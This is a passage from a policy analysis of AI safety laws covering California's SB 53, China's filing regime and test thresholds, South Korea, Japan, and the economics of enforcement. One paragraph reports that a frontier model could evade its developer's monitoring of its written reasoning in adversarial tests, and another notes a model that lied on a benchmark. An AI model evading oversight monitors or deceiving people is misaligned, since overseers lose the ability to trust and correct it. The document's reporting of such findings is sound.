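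A developer can't easily avoid these laws by moving its headquarters. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that each law covers any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state. Only a handful of models exceeded the 10^26 threshold when the firm wrote, but it cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

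### The dispute over OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's framework for SB 53. It is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI must have under the EU's Code, which is why it covers all four risks that the Code requires companies to address.

OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. For cyber offence, a Tier 1 model gives would-be hackers roughly what they could get from public sources, or some technical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model removes the bottlenecks that keep small groups from expanding their attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach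 to that risk "exploratory".

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

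OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which uses different risk levels, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI did publish evidence on that risk. In a safety overview for Astra, it reported that the model could evade the company's monitoring of its written reasoning in adversarial tests, mostly when testers told it to. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The ability to evade such monitoring is part of Tier 2 for loss of control, so the first finding raised the question of whether Astra had reached that tier. According to the Midas Project,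 OpenAI never told readers whether it had.

### What a court would have to decide

A court would need to work out what OpenAI had promised. Forlini summarizes the framework as committing the company to give each new model a risk tier in all four categories, but the framework's wording is weaker. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so its lawyers could argue that tiers are optional. In the section on accepting risk, however, OpenAI says without qualification that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".

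The court would then have to decide whether any such promise included publication, since OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately. According to the framework, OpenAI documents its results in a Model Report and publishes "details" in system cards or elsewhere. It treats the Model Report as equivalent to California's transparency report, but the Model Report goes confidentially to the EU's AI Office, while California's report must be on a public website. A tier that appeared only in the Model Report wouldn't help OpenAI if California required it to be public.

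SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework, including the results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under its framework, it had to summarise the outcome; otherwise, it would have to explain why the framework didn't require an assessment. OpenAI's best answer is probably that its existing tests were the assessment and that a summary can report results without using the word "tier". That works well for cybersecurity, where a "critical" rating arguably gives the public as much information as "Tier 3" would, but it is less convincing for loss of control, where readers had test results but no overall rating.

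Harmful manipulation raises a separate problem because SB 53 defines a framework as a company's protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the statute doesn't include manipulation among the ways a catastrophe could happen. OpenAI could argue that its promises about manipulation are binding only in Europe, if at all. OpenAI's framework also has no tiers for manipulation, so the company had none to assign.

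Based on the published text, the claim that OpenAI had to provide a recognisable assessment of loss of control looks stronger than the claim that it had to provide a tier in all four categories, which looks weak.

If OpenAI lost, the court would also have to count the violations. It could count three defective reports as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million. If it counted each missing tier separately, there would be nine violations (three releases times three categories with tiers) and a maximum of $9 million. The company's public statement that it was complying might be another violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

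An earlier argument about OpenAI's wording began in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported.

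### Do vague promises pay?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers: early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. A company that discovers a better test can add it to its framework within weeks, without waiting for a legislature to act.

The design also requires little expertise from the state at first. An official with no training in machine learning can compare a framework with a system card and notice that a rating is missing, which is roughly what the Midas Project did. Checking whether a rating is right takes far more expertise, which SB 53 doesn't require the state to have.

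Suppose Larkfield promises not to release a model if attackers beat its safeguards in more than 5% of attempts, and a rival promises "appropriate safeguards informed by a holistic assessment". Both then release models whose safeguards fail in 9% of attempts. The models are equally risky, but the Attorney General has a straightforward case against Larkfield and hardly any against the rival. Larkfield's lawyers would surely recommend the rival's wording for the next draft.

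Gallagher makes this argument for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and sees the pattern at Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. OpenAI's legal framework also describes what a model in each tier can do but does not list the safeguards that each tier requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the company's practices that go beyond the law.

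Evidence from two companies doesn't prove that the law made promises vaguer. Companies were already loosening commitments for commercial reasons before SB 53 took effect, as Gallagher's examples show. In August 2025, xAI ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular benchmark. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model for programmers. Outsiders could spot the problem immediately because xAI had committed to a specific number.

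SB 53 limits the benefit of moving promises into a voluntary document. Its ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. If Anthropic claimed to follow its voluntary policy and didn't, the Attorney General could still have a case. But the ban doesn't stop a company from openly weakening its policy or from promising little in the first place.

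Audits like those in Illinois can't solve this on their own. An auditor can confirm that a company used "appropriate safeguards" without learning whether they were any good, and Gallagher expects Anthropic's legal framework would pass easily. Gallagher attributes to the policy analyst Dean Ball the argument that legislators shouldn't fix technical standards while the technology is changing so fast. This is a persuasive reason not to legislate test methods and numerical limits, but a weaker reason to let a company publish no limit at all. A state could require every framework to contain a measurable threshold and a named response to crossing it, and let the company choose both. New York's demand for a framework "in detail" may give its new office a basis for such a rule.

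## How do China, South Korea and Japan set and enforce the duties?

China sets the kind of numerical limits that SB 53 leaves to each company. Before launching a public chatbot in China, a provider must test the chatbot's answers against fixed pass marks and file the service with the authorities. South Korea's broad AI law has small fines, which the government has postponed until at least January 2027, and Japan's law has none.

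### Filing a service in China

China's Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. AGORA's English version of the full text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), defines a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer such a service. This includes a start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model, but not a university that only uses a model for research.

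Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Regulators evidently read this phrase broadly, since the filed services include assistants built into phones.

In China, providers must file the algorithm with the national internet regulator and the generative service with its provincial office, a process that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing". The national regulator then publishes a list of the services that have completed both filings. A company whose product only calls a filed model can register with the local office instead. Every live product must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, so an app store can easily check whether a chatbot is on the list.

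The Measures call this a filing, not a licence. In practice it works much like approval before launch, and the law firm Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)* describes the security assessment as a pivotal step in bringing a product to market. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing officials cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance.

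### The numbers behind the assessment

The detailed tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But according to its introduction, it supports the filing system, so a provider that ignored it would probably struggle to file. The drafters listed in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, include universities, government institutes and companies that have to pass the tests, such as Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek.

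The standard lists 31 risks:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting ethnic hatred or pornography, and spreading harmful falsehoods
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or harm to their health
- inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance

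An appendix explains how to test for them. These are its main numbers:

| What the tester checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% acceptable |
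| The model's answers, checked by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The bank of 2,000 must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, so whoever builds the bank can choose how to distribute the other 870. The testers must update all three banks at least once a month. They also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords to spot forbidden material, updated weekly.

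The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender, age and health.

### A service that fails, then passes

Yunhe, a hypothetical company, tests a text chatbot. People judge 930 of 1,000 answers acceptable, and the software accepts 945. The model refuses 294 (98%) of the 300 questions it should refuse, but it also refuses 24 (8%) of the 300 it should answer, including one about a peasant revolt in the Ming dynasty. Yunhe's model fails because the limit for refusing questions it should answer is 5%, and a service must meet every threshold in this part of the assessment.

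The engineers retrain the model to refuse less. It now refuses only 12 harmless questions (4%), but its refusals of dangerous questions also fall, to 282 of 300 (94%), three fewer than required. After another round of training, it refuses 287 dangerous questions and 14 harmless ones. If the model's other scores haven't fallen, Yunhe passes this part.

Yunhe passed the main test with 70 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, because the standard requires only 90% to be acceptable. The standard applies this mark, which looks low for a public service, to the model's output before any further processing. Yunhe can still screen answers before users see them.

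The standard sets no pass mark for individual risks, which is a harder problem. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern ethnic hatred, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. Yunhe's model could give an unacceptable answer to all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The standard also lets a provider improve a model using a bank of risky questions and then retest it without a fresh set. The monthly updates help, but a good score could partly reflect practice on similar questions. Passing a test with a fixed list of questions also doesn't show how the model would fare against determined attackers.

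### What the Chinese tests leave out

The standard mainly covers what a model says, while the EU's Code focuses much more on dangerous capabilities. None of the standard's 31 risks covers a model taking over a computer network, helping a novice make a virus or escaping its developer's control. Larkfield's 23% success rate against simulated networks would therefore not be part of the assessment.

The standard has some overlap with testing for dangerous abilities. A request for bomb-making instructions could fall under content that other laws prohibit, and the model would be expected to refuse it. But testers can't tell from a refusal how useful the instructions would be to someone who got past the safeguards. The standard also requires providers to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and to watch for malicious inputs, which are sensible security measures but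 don't measure dangerous abilities.

Chinese experts are aware of this gap. Qiao and colleagues, a group that includes staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, recommend setting capability thresholds in advance and testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. A general AI law could add such duties. In July 2026, China's economic planning agency called for faster work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

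Updates are another weak point. The standard requires companies to have a procedure for reassessing a model in-house after "important" changes, but it doesn't define "important". CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter requirements while companies compete so fiercely and change their models so quickly. Official figures offer slight support for this doubt. In September and October 2026, 133 new services completed their filings and only one existing service changed its filing, though some of the 133 may have been new versions of older services.

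### How China enforces the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest filing notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing and 955 products that call filed models had registered by 31 October 2026. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Providers completed almost 500 filings in those ten months, more than in all of 2025.

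The Interim Measures contain no scale of fines. Under Article 21, regulators penalise violations using other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect in January 2026. If those statutes don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the national regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which could include blocking.

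Regulators use these powers often. In April 2026 they began a campaign against abuses of AI, and their first targets included providers that had not filed or registered their models. By early July they had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and removed nine open-source datasets, according to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report carried by the state news agency Xinhua.

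The second phase focused on harmful content, such as fake disaster footage and impersonation. By September, regulators had dealt with at least 2,400 more websites and apps. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) describes platforms whose AI characters produced obscene material. Those that refused to make corrections faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

Chinese regulators also punish large companies. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported in April that regulators had punished three platforms and the individuals responsible. One of the platforms was the video-editing app Jianying, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). The measures included official interviews, warnings and orders to fix the labelling.

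Providers can also face prosecution. In January 2026, a court heard the appeal in China's first criminal conviction of an AI service provider over pornographic content, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

These figures show that enforcement is frequent, but not how well it works. The total of 14,000 combines missing filings, weak filters, missing labels and attempts to corrupt training data. The regulator hasn't said how many products fell into each group, how many fines it issued or how large they were. The government that ran the campaign also published the figures, so it may have chosen flattering examples. None of the published cases concerns a model's dangerous capabilities, which is unsurprising because the standard has no test for them.

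### South Korea's law and its missing models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires no approval before launch. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and must clearly label output that people could mistake for reality, according to Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. They must also tell users in advance about "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems for deciding who gets a loan.

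Article 32 contains the duty closest to the EU's. It requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to be ready to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a system can be both "high-performance" under Article 32 and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

The compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that when the Act took effect, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. That is surprising, because Crowell & Moring counted a handful of models above 10^26. Both claims could be correct, since Asia News Network describes training compute as only one of the technical indicators. But under a strict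 reading of those indicators, Article 32 might not apply to any provider.

As more companies train models with over 10^26 FLOP, the government will find it harder to maintain that nobody qualifies. Larkfield 2 would still fall below the threshold if its training took, say, 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### A fine smaller than a salary

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists three grounds for it: failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative in Korea, and disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. Failing to assess a large model's risks is not among them, so the science ministry could apparently fine a company for this only if the company disobeyed an order to do the assessment.

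Foreign companies must appoint a representative if they reach any one of three thresholds, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. The thresholds are revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, and an average of a million daily users in Korea.

According to Cooley, the ministry can suspend a service that endangers safety. Suspension is a much greater threat than a fine, because a week offline could easily cost a provider with a million Korean users more than the maximum fine.

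Providers are also unlikely to be fined for now. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period of at least one year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2025, to give companies time and support to prepare. Some had asked for more, but Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves, though it promised to enforce them flexibly.

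Accounts differ on whether the grace period suspends investigations as well as fines. AlgeriaTech maintains that it suspends only fines. Yoo (2026) reported that it also covers fact-finding investigations, and the International Trade Administration says both are generally deferred, with exceptions. The last two accounts are more convincing because they agree with each other and Yoo was reporting the government's own announcement. A provider that ignores its duties in 2026 therefore runs little risk of an investigation or a fine.

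Critics think this was intentional. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents in which the stated aim is an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government renamed the law's oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI *Strategy* Committee.

The ministry's case for postponing fines is stronger for small companies than for large ones. A start-up with five employees may need a year and the ministry's help desk to work out whether its product is high-impact. A company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP can also afford legal advice. The government could have postponed fines for start-ups and enforced Article 32 immediately, although enforcing it would have achieved little if no model met the criteria.

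The earliest date for the first fines is 22 January 2027, and the words "at least" leave room for an extension.

### What Japan can do without fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force in September 2025. Article 7 requires companies that use AI technologies to cooperate with national and local government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing, as Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains. The Act also has no compute threshold for safety tests, no filing requirement and no deadline for reporting incidents.

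Article 16 instead lets the government investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and then give companies guidance and advice. The government can also publish information about a case. A company that sells to banks or hospitals might fear publicity more than a $20,000 fine, but an anonymous developer with no reputation to protect probably would not. Other Japanese laws, such as the one on personal data, still carry penalties.

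The Act also requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. The latest version came out in March 2026, with 42 pages of main text and 185 pages of annexes, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company. It is the first version to cover AI agents and robots. The government plans to expand its AI safety institute to about 200 staff. The expansion wouldn't give the institute power over companies, but it could help officials judge whether a provider's safety claims are credible.

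The state is also a customer. TIMEWELL reports that the government plans to give 100,000 public servants access to generative AI. Officials could, without a new law, refuse to buy from a provider that declined to share its test results.

Japan chose this approach deliberately. The government's goal, according to the official outline on its Japanese Law Translation website, is to become "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* connects the design to a policy called agile governance, which is based on the view that rigid rules written in advance will soon be obsolete and may hold back innovation.

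That reasoning doesn't rule out penalties, though. Japan could still fine a company that lied to an investigator or refused to answer questions, while leaving test methods in guidelines that officials revise every year.

### How providers behave under the three systems

Suppose Larkfield wanted to offer Larkfield 2 to the public in all three countries, again assuming that its training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

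| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Pass a security assessment and complete the filing | Prepare notices and labels; appoint a representative if large enough | No filing or approval under the Act |
| Duty to test for dangerous abilities | None in the standard | None, because the model is below the threshold | None |
| If Larkfield ignores its duties | Removal, suspension or blocking; fines under other laws | No fine before 22 January 2027, then up to 30 million won | Guidance, advice and possible publicity |

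China's system has the clearest effect on what companies do. A headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple completed a filing in November 2026 to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops. During the campaign, Huawei added a check on filings and labels to its app store, so a product without a filing number could be kept from customers without any action by an official. The AI company Zhipu began checking conversations in which a user's intentions change over several messages. The state news agency reported both changes, but its reports include no measurements of the results.

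The same campaign is evidence that many providers didn't comply. In three months, regulators acted against 14,000 products, more than six times as many as had filed or registered by the end of October. The comparison is rough, because the 14,000 included small agents and products whose breaches had nothing to do with filing. Still, thousands of products reached the public with some kind of violation despite the requirement to file before launch.

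The growth in filings is also hard to interpret. Companies may have filed because they feared removal, or because they had more products to launch. The number of products launched without filing would help distinguish between these explanations, but regulators don't publish it.

South Korea and Japan offer much less evidence. Korea has postponed the inspections that would show whether providers label their output or assess their risks. According to a Ynet headline, start-ups warned about compliance burdens, which suggests that some companies took the law seriously before any fines applied, but complaints about a duty don't prove that anyone carried it out. In Japan, the length of the guidelines and the size of the safety institute show what the government has done but not how many providers follow the guidelines. A provider that follows them may do so because a customer or a foreign law requires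 the same thing.

The Chinese record suggests that providers respond to a duty when a regulator or an app store can quickly check compliance and keep an offending product off the market. Filing numbers and video labels are easy to check in this way. A claim that a model can't help someone build a weapon is much harder to check, and none of the three countries has yet shown that it can enforce a duty to prove such a claim.

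## Why are duties without enforcement considered weak?

The argument for enforcement is that commercial pressure often discourages careful safety testing, and a company that resists this pressure can lose out to one that doesn't. A provider that expects nobody to check its safety claims may still test its models carefully, because its engineers may worry about the danger and a disaster would be bad for business.

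### Why cutting corners pays

Testing costs money and delays the release. The delay can easily cost more than the testing, because a model earns nothing before release and may be out of date within months. If Larkfield spends two more weeks attacking its own safeguards, it loses two weeks of sales, and some customers sign up with a rival.

Most of the harm from skipping those two weeks would fall on other people. If criminals used Larkfield 2 to lock a hospital's files, the hospital and its patients would bear most of the loss. Larkfield would pay only if somebody traced the attack to its model, sued and won. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. A company that compares the cost of testing only with its own possible losses will stop testing sooner than the public would like.

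Customers can't easily correct this because they can't see how much effort a company put into safety. A hospital can compare the prices and speed of two models, but it doesn't know whether the testers spent four hours or four hundred trying to break the safeguards, so the more careful company can't charge extra for its care. Specialists have a similar problem. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but the institute had to assume the companies' official reports were true because it couldn't verify them.

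A company that holds back also gives its rivals an opportunity. The table uses invented figures to show how Larkfield's profit from a new model, in millions of dollars, depends on what Larkfield and a similar rival do.

| | Rival tests for two more weeks | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield tests for two more weeks | 100 | 70 |
| Larkfield releases at once | 140 | 90 |

Whatever the rival does, Larkfield earns more by releasing at once. The rival faces the same choice, so both release at once. Each earns $90 million, rather than the $100 million each would have earned if both had tested, because they lose money on repairs and disappointed customers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table doesn't include the hospital's losses. An expected penalty of more than $40 million for skipping the tests would make testing the better choice whatever the rival does.

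Some companies have changed their promises in the way this argument predicts. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry.

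A company can make a pledge conditional in good faith, because if Larkfield paused alone and a careless rival took its customers, the public might be no safer. That is a reason for a rule that binds both companies, and the rule will reassure Larkfield only if somebody enforces it against the rival.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than the expected penalty:

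expected penalty = chance of detection and sanction × size of penalty

If a regulator discovers 40% of violations and penalises a quarter of those, the chance is 10%.

Suppose Larkfield has annual worldwide turnover of $10 billion and would gain $40 million by skipping the two weeks of tests, as in the first column above. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Larkfield's maximum would be $300 million.

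| Chance of detection and sanction | Expected penalty with a $1 million cap | Expected penalty at 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $15 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $30 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $60 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $300 million |

Under the $1 million cap, Larkfield profits from skipping the tests even if it is certain to be punished. A court could count several violations, but it would have to count more than 40, and impose the maximum penalty for each, to cancel the gain.

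A fixed cap is weakest against the biggest companies, because their gain from an early release grows with their sales while the penalty stays the same. If a delay costs a company 0.4% of turnover, as in this example, a $1 million penalty exceeds that cost only when turnover is below $250 million. SB 53's penalties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, so on these figures the cap would not deter any company it covers.

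The 3% maximum fine deters Larkfield from skipping the tests only if the chance of a sanction is above about 13% ($40 million ÷ $300 million). Regulators also rarely start at the maximum. If the European Commission fined Larkfield a tenth of the maximum, $30 million, the fine would cost less than the delay even if it were certain.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. But the EU's duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them, so the size of the maximum fine made little difference during that year.

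The chance of detection depends on a government's ability to check what companies do, and many governments have little ability to do so. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were relatively weak in verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

### What the formula leaves out

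Besides a fine, a company might fear a court injunction, which orders it to stop doing something, or a regulator with the power to take its product off the market. If a two-week delay costs Larkfield $40 million, a twelve-week ban might cost about $240 million, nearly as much as the maximum EU fine. A ban also costs a large company more than a small one, so the statute doesn't need to set the penalty as a percentage of revenue.

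A company can lose customers and staff because of bad publicity. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluations, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. But the threat of bad publicity only works if outsiders can find out what the company did, so it has the same weakness as the market for safe models.

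Lawsuits can also expose information a company would prefer to keep private. In the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial through a process called discovery. If a patient's family sued Larkfield, their lawyers could request the emails in which managers decided to skip the tests and compare them with the company's published framework. The damages could be far larger than a regulator's fine. A company that expects such lawsuits may behave better, or it may put less in writing.

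Many companies also obey laws simply because they are laws. Their lawyers advise against breaking them, and few executives want to tell a board that they broke the law because the fine was small. The calculation above therefore probably exaggerates how often companies would ignore a $1 million penalty. It is more accurate for doubtful cases, where a manager can tell the board that two more weeks of tests weren't strictly necessary.

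### What happened to the voluntary promises

Sixteen AI companies made eight promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Among other things, they promised to protect their models from theft, to report the models' limitations and to have testers attack the models. The White House created no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises, and they faced no penalty for breaking them.

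In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest with 13%.

The companies had the most to show where keeping a promise also helped them sell their products. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps with marketing. But eleven scored zero on protecting their models from theft, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

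However, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good security and sensible reasons not to describe it. The study also can't show what the promises achieved, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them; OpenAI, for example, might still have scored 83%.

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the twenty had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

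The latest follow-up, the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, covers nine leading companies, seven of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Two years after the summit, five of those seven had published a framework, but Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Mistral had not. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code, so it may have a framework that only the AI Office can read.

A company can publish a safety framework without committing to much. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

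Those scores are low partly because the standard is high, since aviation had decades to develop its practices. A company may also do more than it has promised in writing. But the companies could have promised a good deal more without inventing anything new, because a company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%.

Companies have also rewritten their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level partly by whether AI made research progress twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It changed this to progress faster than "historical rates", without giving a number, while announcing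 that it had "sharpened" its levels.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, which makes the revisions look more one-sided than they were. With those included, 48% of the changes weakened a framework and 52% added to it or strengthened it. More worryingly, companies were less open about the weakenings. Companies that published an account of their revisions failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently.

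California's SB 53 has required companies to explain revisions since January 2026, but this doesn't seem to have improved disclosure yet. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly identify 60% of the changes before that date and 67% after it. These figures are weak evidence of the law's effect because they cover only three revisions before that date and five after, some of them by companies that may not be subject to the law.

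### A law that the city hardly checked

New York City's Local Law 144 is binding and carries penalties, but the authorities do little to find violations. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

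In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). A later, broader search by Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 audit reports in total by November 2024. About 2% of the 500 largest American companies had one.

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool does, so two companies could use the same software and reach different conclusions, depending on how much weight they say a recruiter gives the score. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law or is exempt. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation.

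The city did little to find out beyond waiting for complaints, and the researchers knew of none when they published their study. The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the responsible department.

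The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. If all of those were real violations, the city detected about 6% of them. At that rate, a company risking the full $547,500 would face an expected penalty of about $32,000 a year, even if the city fined every violation it detected.

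That estimate covers only employers that had published something. If an employer published nothing, the department had no audit to review, so under this approach ignoring the law was safer than complying badly. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

The law had some effect even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools. But employers can go back to reading applications by hand, whereas an AI company can hardly stop making models to avoid a safety assessment.

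Providers of advanced models are also easier to find than employers that use hiring software, because there are few of them, they advertise their products, and a compute threshold is much clearer than the word "substantially". The two cases are more alike when a regulator has to judge whether a company's assessment was good enough. As in New York, an official could review the document and miss most of its faults.

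### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has a longer record of policing itself. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical producers in Canada and then the United States responded with Responsible Care, a programme of rules on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The American trade association made participation a condition of membership, but at first it required no outside inspections and did little to punish members that ignored the rules.

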